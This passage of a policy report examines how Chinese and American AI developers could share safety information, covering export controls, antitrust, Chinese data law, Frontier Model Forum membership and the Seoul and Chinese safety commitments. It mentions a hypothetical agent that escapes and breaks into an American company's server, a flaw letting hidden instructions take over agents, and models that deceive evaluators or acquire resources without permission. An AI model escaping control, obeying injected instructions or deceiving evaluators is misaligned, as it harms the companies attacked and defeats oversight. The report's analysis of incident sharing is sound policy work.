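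A shared incident form or a severity scale for jailbreaks would fit this definition fairly well if the companies meant to publish it. Zhipu's engineers could help draft the scale, and American engineers could explain their reasoning. The companies could probably also compare how they had applied the scale to the same example. It would be much harder to argue that the exception covers a continuing exchange of new jailbreaks, because the participants would not be developing or applying a standard.

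Some organisations wanted BIS to go further. One said that restrictions on activities outside the definition deprived its members of time-sensitive information about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities. Another warned that large listed companies might withhold the flaws they discovered if they could not take part. BIS accepted that limits on sharing harm security, but it responded by exempting standards work, and the final text contains no separate exception for threat information. An American developer can therefore help Zhipu write a standard form for reporting flaws, but may need a licence to send Zhipu a completed one.

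### Competition law

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, including trade with foreign nations, so an agreement that includes a Chinese company can still violate it. Courts treat some agreements as illegal "per se", without weighing any benefits. These are typically agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", comparing the benefits with the harm to competition.

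In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) applies this distinction to AI developers. He thinks that sharing incident reports and testing one another's models are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most such work under the rule of reason. A competitor learns little from a description of a vulnerability about the sender's prices or the release date of its next model. But if two companies exchange their release plans, each knows how long it can wait without losing customers, and they may compete less even if they never agree to anything. Access to an unreleased model falls awkwardly between these cases because a competitor may be able to infer release plans from it.

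An agreement to delay a release is riskier still, because a delay restricts output. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which developers pause work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk depends on how they arrange the pause:

- If each developer decides alone, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If the developers sign a contract to pause whenever one of their models fails, a court may well treat it as illegal per se.
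- If each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor, one company's failed test still stops another company's work, so the arrangement may look like a joint restriction. The auditor's independence and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, complying with it does not violate competition law.

Chinese participation makes this problem worse. The two American competition agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), used to have guidelines that generally treated a research collaboration as safe if at least three independent efforts could substitute for it. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. A pause that included every leading American and Chinese developer would be effective because it would leave few substitutes, but a competition authority would dislike it for the same reason.

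Felstead surveys several remedies. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to cover temporary, reviewable safety pauses. The Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for joint research and can limit damages. Congress could also create an exemption for sharing information about frontier risks, modelled on a 2015 law about cyber threats. The agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety work. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement.

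The letter looks like the best first step for a limited exchange with Chinese companies, since it needs no new law and the department would be judging a specific plan. But the department may decline to state its intentions or change its mind later, and its answer does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. The letter also would not resolve questions about export controls, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists as a separate risk for companies that coordinate a slowdown.

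The US government appears to have issued neither a waiver nor new guidance on AI safety by mid-November 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked in September for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that, in his personal opinion, people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption at the same time. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it.

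The Justice Department has been more encouraging. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, the head of the department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, and that the department was considering guidance. Both agencies were also rewriting their general guidelines on collaboration, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). But on 17 November, the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still treated the need for an exemption or clearer guidance as an open question.

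Until the agencies publish something new, the closest official text is their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which they say that properly designed sharing of technical threat information is unlikely to raise competition concerns. The statement does not cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. Private parties can sue companies that discuss those subjects, even if officials are friendly. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow technological progress.

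### Chinese law

Chinese rules matter most when information leaves China, as it would in the test case. A 2021 regulation on security flaws in "network products", which include software, applies most directly. It requires a company that learns of a flaw in its own product to report it to the industry ministry within two days. It also bars anyone from sharing information about an unpublished flaw with a foreign organisation other than the product's maker.

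In the test case, the Chinese developer could report the weakness to a foreign company that makes the affected software. It probably could not send the details to the American company or other foreign developers until the weakness was public, but it could still send the American company the short notice. It is less clear whether the regulation covers a jailbreak, because a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards differs from an ordinary software flaw.

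Under the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both in force since 2021, a Chinese developer may need to pass a government security assessment before it sends the logs abroad. The requirement applies to "important data", whose misuse could harm national security or the public, and to personal information about large numbers of people. Rules from March 2024 exempt many small transfers and let companies assume that data is not "important" unless the authorities have identified it as such. A developer could reduce the problem by removing users' details and sending only the entries about the attack. The Data Security Law also prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without approval, so a Chinese developer might hesitate to share the logs if it expected the American company to pass them to the FBI.

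State secrecy rules are harder to plan for because officials decide what is secret and outsiders may not know what counts. The risk is greatest for developers that do government work. China's revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, also requires people with access to secrets to get permission before going abroad.

China restricts technology exports too. Its commerce ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence, and in 2020 it added some AI technologies, including personalised recommendation. Under the rules, technical cooperation can count as export, as can trade and investment. Chinese companies have nevertheless published the weights of many models. If China adopted the export limits it was reportedly considering in July 2026, joint testing of an unreleased model might need approval from both governments.

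China's travel restrictions on AI staff seem to be mostly informal. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would disclose confidential information. An unpublished instruction is hard to verify, and it may have changed since. Chinese lab leaders talked to American visitors in Shanghai in July 2026. An organiser who wanted both groups at a meeting would do better to hold it in Shanghai or Singapore than in San Francisco.

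### The DeepSeek procurement order

In October 2026 the US government made association with DeepSeek more awkward without restricting dialogue. The Department of Homeland Security had ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying the Chinese developer's products and remove them from their systems, according to an Energy Department notice of 27 October cited by Global Times. The notice mentioned supply-chain and data-security risks. Global Times is Chinese state media, but its account of the notice is fairly specific.

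The order applies to what civilian agencies buy and use. A private company can still run DeepSeek's models or meet its staff, and Microsoft, an FMF member, had already offered DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud customers. But association carries a political risk, because an American company that sells to the government would have to explain why it was exchanging safety information with a developer whose products the government considered too risky for its own computers. Some companies will decide that the exchange is not worth this risk, especially if its benefits are confidential and the membership list is public.

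### One vulnerability report, three routes

Suppose an American developer finds a flaw in a Chinese company's open-weight model that lets a hidden instruction take control of any agent built on it. The developer writes a report with a description, a working demonstration and a suggested fix.

If an American developer openly publishes a report on a model vulnerability, the information is outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and a Chinese company can read it like anyone else. Competition law is unlikely to be a problem, since the report contains no prices or business plans. But criminals can read the report too, so the developer would normally want to have a fix ready first. For open-weight models, a fix helps only partly, because copies of the old version stay in circulation.

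A developer that privately sends the report to a Chinese company not on the Entity List is probably exporting technology, but probably does not need a licence. BIS controls some technology for developing "intrusion software" but excludes the disclosure of a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it, so the report would most likely be EAR99. The developer should still check for other restrictions, such as those on military use, and leave out attack code that the recipient does not need. It should also assume that, if the 2021 regulation applies, the Chinese company will report the flaw to China's industry ministry within two days.

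If the company is Zhipu, sending the same EAR99 report requires a licence, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. The standards exception does not apply, because the two companies are fixing a product, not developing a standard. The American developer also cannot send the report through an unlisted company that it knows will pass it on. It could send a warning with no technical content, if its lawyers agreed that the warning was not "technology" under the export rules. It could also publish the details, but attackers might use them before Zhipu had a fix. That would put American customers at risk too, since they can now run Zhipu's model on Amazon's cloud.

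## Admitting Chinese companies to an existing body

In principle, the simplest way to connect Chinese and American developers is for a Chinese developer to join a body that the American ones already use. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) could admit one without changing its membership criteria. Its members are unlikely to want this at the moment, and a Chinese company might not want it either.

### Two applicants and the FMF's criteria

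The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) asks applicants for frontier capability, a record of safety and a clear intention to contribute, and describes the evidence it expects for each. None of this mentions nationality, ownership or headquarters location. The FMF is a business league under American tax law, which does not restrict it to American members either. Zhipu and Alibaba are useful test cases for the criteria because they differ considerably. Zhipu is a start-up on the Entity List, while Alibaba is a very large company that sells cloud computing as well as building models.

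To meet the Frontier Model Forum's capability requirement, an applicant must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum accepts either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities as evidence that a model is at the frontier. Under its 12-month rule, a model released in June 2026 would have to beat the best models of June 2025.

Zhipu probably passes, because its GLM-5.2 model fell well within that limit in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) also judges the models of Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot to be nearly as powerful as those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

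Alibaba's case is less certain. Global Times cites a Bloomberg report from December 2025 that Meta, an FMF member, used Alibaba's Qwen and other models to train a system code-named Avocado. This suggests that Qwen is good, but not that it is at the frontier. Alibaba could also apply as a cloud provider that runs frontier models for its customers, since the criterion covers companies that deploy such models at scale.

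Chinese companies may find it harder to meet the FMF's criterion on safety. The FMF wants applicants to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. Zhipu acknowledged the risks by signing the Seoul Commitments, but in signing it only promised to publish guidelines. Alibaba's Qwen team has published Qwen3Guard, a family of models that detect unsafe prompts and answers. Qwen3Guard is useful, but it does not show which capabilities would make Alibaba hold a model back. Chan notes that the founders of Chinese AI companies, unlike Sam Altman of OpenAI, do not warn about threats to humanity's existence. That need not count against them, because the FMF's criterion does not mention extinction.

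Applicants must also have processes that review a model's safety throughout its life and can delay or suspend its deployment. Chinese developers already face one such process, since most new public-facing models must pass government tests before release. But according to Chan, Chinese rules deal mainly with political content, social stability and harm to users, and the state rather than the company runs the tests. The FMF would presumably want to know what Zhipu does on its own initiative when it finds that a model is good at hacking.

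There are some signs of change. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that the Chinese industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, a Chinese standards body released an updated safety framework in September 2026 that described a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" in AI and called for vigilance about whether people could control its development. Chinese companies can more easily acknowledge these risks in public now that a government document has described them, although the document is not itself a company process.

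The FMF also expects members to support outside research, including third-party evaluations. Open weights help meet this expectation, because British testers could examine GLM-5.2 without Zhipu's cooperation. Publishing weights is not quite the same as supporting evaluations, but existing members' records are not perfect either. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute for testing before release.

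Finally, members must take part in the FMF's workshops and activities and help fund its work for at least three years. If the six members split the FMF's fiscal 2025 revenue of $3 million equally, each would have paid about $500,000. At that rate, a new member would pay roughly $1.5 million over three years, which both applicants should be able to afford. Alibaba also has at least some record of contributing to joint work, since it has given software to the Agentic AI Foundation, the open standards body that several FMF members belong to.

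Both companies seem able to meet any criteria they now fail. The clearest gap is in published guidelines on dangerous capabilities, which either company could write in a few months if it wanted to.

### Obstacles outside the criteria

Meeting the criteria does not entitle a company to join. The FMF says only that it seeks to admit firms that meet them, and its board consists of the applicant's competitors. An industry body that excluded rivals without good reason might face an antitrust complaint, but in the present political climate the members could easily give a reason for excluding a Chinese company.

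Export law would make membership much less valuable to Zhipu. The FMF could probably accept Zhipu's application and fees, but American members could not freely send it unpublished technical information. Zhipu would help to oversee the FMF without being able to use its most valuable service, the sharing of such information.

The FMF is also close to the American government. It says it joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium as a founding member in February 2024. A Chinese member would have to either help advise the US government on AI security or recuse itself from that work, as members of trade associations often do. It would be harder to reassure American officials, who might tell the FMF less if a Chinese company had a seat on its board.

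Chinese companies have their own reasons to hesitate. In September 2026 *China Daily*, a state-owned newspaper, compared the coordination proposed by American AI leaders to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The description also fits the FMF fairly well, though the newspaper was not discussing it. A Chinese company that joined would accept rules that six American competitors wrote and might have to defend that decision at home.

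### The dispute over distillation

The FMF is a particularly difficult place to start because its members now use it against some of the companies that might apply. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect adversarial distillation of their models, identify those responsible and stop them. Cybersecurity companies share information about attackers similarly.

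OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment, according to the syndicated version of the report, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Most of the other details about the effort come from unnamed people. The companies have been more open about the complaint itself:

- OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the capabilities of American laboratories.
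- Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in the same month, and said that the threat "extends beyond any single company or region".
- Google reported an increase in attempts to extract its models' capabilities, in a blog post.

None of the three had shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation. American officials have reportedly estimated that the practice costs the laboratories billions of dollars in profit each year, but that figure comes from one anonymous source.

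The accusations have since spread to more companies. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access its Claude models. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies allege that these companies made millions of requests to American models and hid behind resellers and proxy services known as "transfer stations", and that the Chinese government probably knew. Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, reports that the agencies also advised American developers to share intelligence about the campaigns with one another. At least three FMF members were already doing so.

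None of the six Chinese companies immediately responded to Bloomberg's requests for comment, but China's commerce ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. It had already claimed in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

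The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and the American agencies concede this. But the American complaint is mostly about access. Anyone who trains on Qwen's open weights is using something Alibaba chose to give away, whereas Anthropic does not allow Chinese-controlled companies to use Claude at all. The charge of double standards is therefore a weak answer to claims about fraudulent accounts, but it has more force when American officials treat distillation itself as a national security threat.

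Chen and Li, who write for the state-run *Global Times*, object that the agencies published no evidence. However, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on the output of American models. The review makes it hard to deny that the practice is common, but it is weaker evidence that any particular company used false accounts, or that the Chinese government knew.

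Membership would be very awkward for an accused company such as Alibaba. If the FMF gave Alibaba access to the information channel, Alibaba could learn which patterns of use reveal a distillation campaign. Without that access, Alibaba would be funding an organisation that was investigating it.

The FMF could admit a Chinese company in exchange for a promise not to train on other members' outputs without permission, with a neutral examiner to hear complaints. This would help the American companies, which now have to trace suspicious accounts through layers of proxies. The Chinese company could make the promise without acknowledging any wrongdoing. But the examiner would need data about how the American companies detect distillation, and they may not trust anyone with it. Hindustan Times also reports that uncertainty about antitrust law already limits what the American companies share about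 distillation, and an agreement on whose outputs a competitor may train on would raise harder antitrust questions.

It would be easier to begin with a company that the agencies did not accuse. Their advisory does not name Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu or Huawei. Tencent looks plausible on capability and scale, since its Hunyuan Hy4-preview was the most used model in the first week of September on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. Its usage had risen by 379 percent in a week, so the ranking may partly reflect novelty or an introductory price. A company's absence from the advisory does not show that it did nothing wrong, but an FMF board would not have to explain why it had admitted a company that the FBI had accused three months earlier.

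### Bodies with both American and Chinese members

The Agentic AI Foundation already has both American and Chinese companies as members. Huawei and Lenovo joined in February 2026 as Gold Members, a paid tier. They were among 97 new members, which brought the total to 146 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already members, and the chair of the foundation's governing board works for Amazon. Alibaba joined as a Gold Member in August, when membership had reached 247 (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026).

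The dispute over distillation does not seem to have disrupted this. On 22 October, about six weeks after American agencies accused Alibaba, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had taken on OpenSandbox, Alibaba's software for running agents in isolated environments. It also announced projects from Anthropic and OpenAI that day. Anthropic had itself accused Alibaba in June, so the companies can evidently work together on other subjects despite the dispute.

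This works partly because the foundation's standards and code are public. Huawei learns no secrets by joining, and the export rules do not cover published material or, since 2024, most standards work intended for publication. Other members can also see what Huawei contributes, so they could object to a change that favoured its products before the foundation adopted it. In a threat-sharing group, it would be much harder to catch a member misusing a shared jailbreak.

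A protocol for connecting agents becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, so the foundation has a strong reason to admit new members. But confidential information becomes less secure with each company that receives it. One Chinese company would also have little influence over an organisation with about 300 members, but a large say in one with seven.

Membership can be harder to keep when a body's work is more sensitive. FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to computer security incidents, suspended Huawei in September 2019 because of American export restrictions, a few months after the company was added to the Entity List. The restrictions were a problem because FIRST's members exchange unpublished technical information. FIRST had Chinese members both before and after the suspension, so nationality was not the obstacle.

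The Agentic AI Foundation is therefore a weak precedent for admitting a Chinese company to the FMF's information channel. It is a better precedent for including one in the FMF's work on common standards, such as its jailbreak severity scale, because the FMF publishes the results of that work.

American technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to work on the social effects of AI, and it also admits universities and civil society groups. Baidu joined in October 2018 as its first Chinese member. In June 2020 *Wired* reported that Baidu had not renewed its membership, citing the cost at a time of financial pressure. That explanation is credible, since the partnership published most of its work and Baidu could read it without paying, but many people suspected a political motive because relations between the United States and China were getting worse.

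Baidu's exit suggests two problems for the FMF. The only Chinese member of a body has to explain its presence to critics in both countries. It also needs to get something from membership that it cannot get without joining. In the FMF, that would largely be the confidential information that the American members least want to share.

MLCommons, an American non-profit that runs benchmarks for AI systems, has had Chinese involvement from the beginning, and Alibaba held a seat on its founding board in 2020. Its early benchmarks measured speed, so companies that sell chips and servers had a strong commercial reason to take part. It later developed AILuminate, which tests how often a model gives unsafe answers, and worked with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation on a Chinese-language version. Membership alone does not show that Chinese companies helped write the safety tests. A published score for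 a Chinese open-weight model does not show this either, because anyone can run the model.

AILuminate also shows that an open body can keep some things secret. MLCommons publishes about half of its test prompts for practice and withholds the rest so that developers can't train their models to pass. The rule applies to American and Chinese developers alike, so neither group has reason to take offense. The FMF could do the same for some of its evaluation work, with its staff keeping sensitive test questions from all members' developers.

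### Partial membership

The FMF could also offer a Chinese company something less than full membership. It might make the company an observer, admit it to selected working groups, or admit it as a member but restrict the most sensitive exchanges to an inner tier of members.

An observer attends some meetings and receives some documents but has no vote. This protects the board and the information channel, and the FMF can end the arrangement quietly if it goes badly. It also lets people get to know one another, which could help in an emergency. The main drawback is that an observer has no duty to contribute test results or incident reports, so the American members could end up explaining their work without learning about the observer's. The Chinese side might also complain that an observer can only watch while others write the rules, and the arrangement would not meet Cai Cuihong's demand for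 reciprocity.

The global advisory board that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) once planned could have served a similar purpose. A Chinese scientist could have sat on it without representing any company. This would have given the FMF a connection to Chinese expertise, but not to the people who decide what a Chinese company releases.

Working groups would produce more, and a Chinese developer could join only those whose subject suits an exchange between rivals, such as multilingual testing or a common incident form. Some of this work is needed anyway, such as checking that different assessors agree when they use the Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak severity scale. American and Chinese teams could each score the same set of old jailbreaks, some in English and some in Chinese, that developers have already fixed and published, and then compare scores. Neither side would reveal a working attack,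 and the Forum would find out whether its scale works outside the companies that wrote it.

This arrangement protects the information channel by limiting what members discuss with the Chinese company rather than the company's status. It takes more work to run because subjects overlap. An engineer who wants to explain why a jailbreak deserves a high score may use an example that another member shared in confidence. The meetings need a strict chair, and the same few safety staff may sit in both the open group and the private channel. The Chinese company would also do the work of a member without having a vote, which it may not accept for long.

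With an inner tier, the Chinese company would be a full member for most purposes, but only some members would share threat information. The FMF already has most of the structure for this, because its information-sharing agreement is a separate contract that members signed nearly two years after the FMF began. A new member could join without signing it, or could sign a version that covered fewer kinds of information.

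The companies could instead restrict individual items. Security organisations use a labelling system called the Traffic Light Protocol, in which the sender marks how widely each document may be shared. The American agencies marked their distillation advisory "clear", which means anyone may pass it on. If FMF members used such labels, an American company could send most items to every member and a few only to named recipients. A Chinese member would then receive whatever each sender was willing to share with it, rather than a package the board had negotiated in advance. But a company that is unsure how to label an item will probably choose the more restrictive label, so over time the Chinese member might receive little.

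Every form of partial membership carries a risk that candid discussion will move elsewhere. Safety staff share embarrassing information, such as a safeguard that failed, because they know who is listening. If a Chinese competitor joins the meeting, or the Chinese government might read the minutes, they will say less there and call their American counterparts afterwards. The meeting will then continue with little to discuss. Smaller American members could also miss out on information, since they might not get the calls.

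Some FMF members may already share information without the rest. Bloomberg's report on distillation named only three of the six members as taking part, although it did not say that they had excluded the others. Outsiders would struggle to notice a decline in sharing after a Chinese company joined, because the FMF does not publish how many items its members exchange. The FMF could privately count these items before and after admission, and treat a sharp fall as a reason to change the arrangement.

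An inner tier is more transparent than the alternatives because everyone knows the private conversation exists. But members can also easily move anything difficult into it, which may leave the outer tier with only material that is already public.

### The test case

In the test case, a Chinese developer's escaped agent has broken into an American company's server. The American company needs a notice it can believe, and other developers need the fix.

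Suppose first that the developer is a full member of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and is not on the Entity List. Its security staff already know their counterparts and have a channel to reach them. The agreement covers the incident, since the FMF's *FMF Information Sharing* lists "model autonomy" among the capabilities of concern. The notice could arrive within an hour or two of the decision to send it. If the American company is also a member, its staff will see the notice where they normally look for such warnings. If it is not, the FMF's staff will have to find the right person at the company, which could take much of a day.

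The American company would have somewhat more reason to believe the notice than one from a stranger. It could compare a few log entries with its own records, and the developer's lawyers might release more of the logs because the agreement limits how they can be used. A fellow member would also risk its reputation within the group. But if the American company had spent the previous year tracing fraudulent accounts to the same developer, it might not trust the developer much.

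The fix would reach the other members more slowly than the notice, because FMF membership does not lift China's restrictions on sharing unpublished flaws abroad. The developer would first have to tell the software's maker, which could then send a fix to the other FMF members or publish it. If the weakness were in an open-source project such as a shared sandbox for agents, the maintainers could do this quickly, though attackers could also read a published fix.

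If the developer were Zhipu, it could still send the notice. The American company might want to reply with details of what the agent did on its server, so that Zhipu could find the cause, but it might need a licence to send them.

All of this assumes that the developer reports the problem. Sharing under the agreement is voluntary, and the FMF's strongest sanction would presumably be to expel a member that stayed silent. Chinese officials might also forbid the notice. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer discusses how China might react to a major AI security incident, and its handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would withhold information about what had happened. The test case is smaller, and an early private notice might keep it small. But a company that needed official permission could easily miss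 the hours when the notice would help most.

An observer could send the same notice almost as quickly if the FMF had given it an emergency contact. FMF staff would pass the message on and could confirm that it came from the right people. But the observer would not have signed an agreement on how recipients may use what it sends, so its lawyers would probably withhold the logs until someone had negotiated terms. Without them, the American company would know whose agent it was but have little evidence about whether anyone had sent it deliberately.

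A Chinese developer that belonged only to a working group could report an incident quickly if the group had already agreed on an incident form and a list of people to call. The developer could fill in the form in minutes, and the American company would know how to read it. If the group dealt with multilingual testing instead, the developer would have email addresses for some linguists and evaluators, who would then have to work out which colleagues to alert.

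With an inner tier, the notice would reach the members quickly, and the American company would then raise the matter in the private channel. Other members there might recognise the weakness or recall similar earlier intrusions. They could speak freely about whether the developer was telling the truth, which is the purpose of the tier. But the developer would not hear their doubts, and could not send the log entries that might resolve them unless someone asked.

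## Separate but matching safety commitments

Companies can accept similar duties without belonging to the same organisation. Each group writes its own list of commitments for its members to sign, and outsiders compare the two lists and what the signatories do. Chinese companies can then make commitments without accepting rules written by their American competitors, who do not have to admit anyone to their own group. A loose version of this arrangement has existed since December 2024, although nobody seems to have planned it.

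The first list is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. The 16 original signatories included all six current members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), as well as xAI, France's Mistral AI, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea. Zhipu was the only Chinese company.

The second list is the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, which 17 companies signed in December 2024 under the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). CAICT, a state think tank, largely leads the AIIA's work. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine). Of the eight Chinese developers most relevant here, only Moonshot did not sign.

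### The two texts compared

The table is based on the English copies of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments | How close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats"; risk assessment before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Expert red-teaming before a release or update; priority for reasoning and decision-making, and for uses such as healthcare, finance and law | Close on timing; different on threats and outside testers |
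| Transparency | A published safety framework; public reports on capabilities, limitations and how the company carries out its promises | Disclosure of safety measures, capabilities, limitations and potential risks, through model documentation or service agreements | Close, but only Seoul signatories owe a framework |
| Risk thresholds | Thresholds for intolerable risk, and no development or deployment if the company cannot stay below them | "Realistic" risk baselines and a process for reducing risks | Far apart |
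| Data and infrastructure security | Cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights | Defences against data poisoning, encryption, access controls, penetration tests and an incident response plan | The Chinese list is fuller |
| Open-source models | No specific clause | "Appropriate" safety measures for open-source work | Only the Chinese list has a clause |

The most important difference is over thresholds. Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, and none of its safeguards reliably prevents this. A Seoul signatory should already have decided whether that risk is intolerable and explained how it drew the line. If the risk is intolerable, the company has promised not to release the model. A Chinese signatory with the same result has promised to have a process for dealing with the risk, but not that the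 process can lead it to withhold the model. It could treat its "risk baselines" as thresholds, but it chooses them itself and has no clear duty to publish them.

The red-teaming clauses also cover different dangers. A company that tests whether its model gives wrong drug doses is doing what the Chinese list describes. It could do this thoroughly without ever testing whether the model helps with weapons, the sort of severe threat the Seoul signatories had in mind. However, the Chinese commitments apply to AI models generally, while the Seoul Commitments apply only to frontier models.

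The open-source clause would probably be the most useful for the Seoul signatories to copy. Several of them publish weights, and a promise to protect unreleased weights does not help once the weights are public. But the clause's "appropriate" measures could mean almost anything. A more useful version would commit companies to testing each open-weight model with its safeguards removed before publishing it, since some users will remove them.

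### Where the Chinese text came from

The organisers of the Seoul Commitments wanted more Chinese signatories and approached Chinese companies before the summit, according to Singer (2025) in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Singer does not think the companies' absence necessarily showed a lack of interest. He argues that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly, because the two contain similar promises and sometimes identical language. For example, both pledge to use AI against society's greatest problems, which is not an obvious commitment for a safety document.

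Singer sees this as part of a pattern. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. In his view, a policy lasts longer in China if officials can trace it to Chinese roots, so a domestic text can prepare the way for an international one. He suggests that the Chinese text puts less emphasis on red lines because the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This is a plausible interpretation, but the drafters have not said so themselves.

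China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects to Singer's description of the two texts as a "surprising consensus". It argues that the Communist Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The objection is strongest where the wording is vague. For example, a Chinese company might count tests for politically sensitive answers towards its promise of safety testing, which an American reader would not recognise as the same duty. The objection is much weaker for data poisoning and penetration tests, because these terms mean roughly the same thing in both countries.

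The political connection could also make the Chinese promises more effective. Singer notes that AIIA working groups produced recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that these later formed the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects a promise to become law has a reason to start keeping it. Promises about dangerous capabilities had not become law by autumn 2026. China's latest safety framework describes models that deceive evaluators or acquire resources without permission, but it imposes no duties linked to a model's capability.

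### Later signatures and revisions

Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul Commitments on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic AI (MLex, 2025). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page lists that date as its last update. Singer had hoped that Paris would bring in more Chinese companies, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not sign. MiniMax and 01.AI signed only three weeks after the United States put Zhipu on its Entity List, so the listing did not deter them. All three Chinese signatories have also signed the Chinese commitments, which shows that a company can accept both.

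The Chinese text has changed more. In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) released an updated version. *Special Edition* (2025), by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group that follows AI safety in China, compares it with the original. The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth, which had been mostly about research, now also covers preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing the misuse of AI in high-risk situations, but it does not define those risks. A new seventh commitment covers international dialogue and the exchange of best practices on risk.

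The revision moved the Chinese list slightly closer to the Seoul one, but it still lacks a clause on stopping. The original sixth commitment also usefully mentioned "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, while the revised one names neither technology.

Five companies joined the original 17: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecommunications company ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models, and Moonshot had still not joined. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from this second round, which seems inconsistent with Concordia AI's count, since DeepSeek was one of the original 17. The "second round" may have been a plan for later work that no company had yet signed. DeepSeek does not appear to have withdrawn its signature.

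### Whether the Seoul signatories have complied

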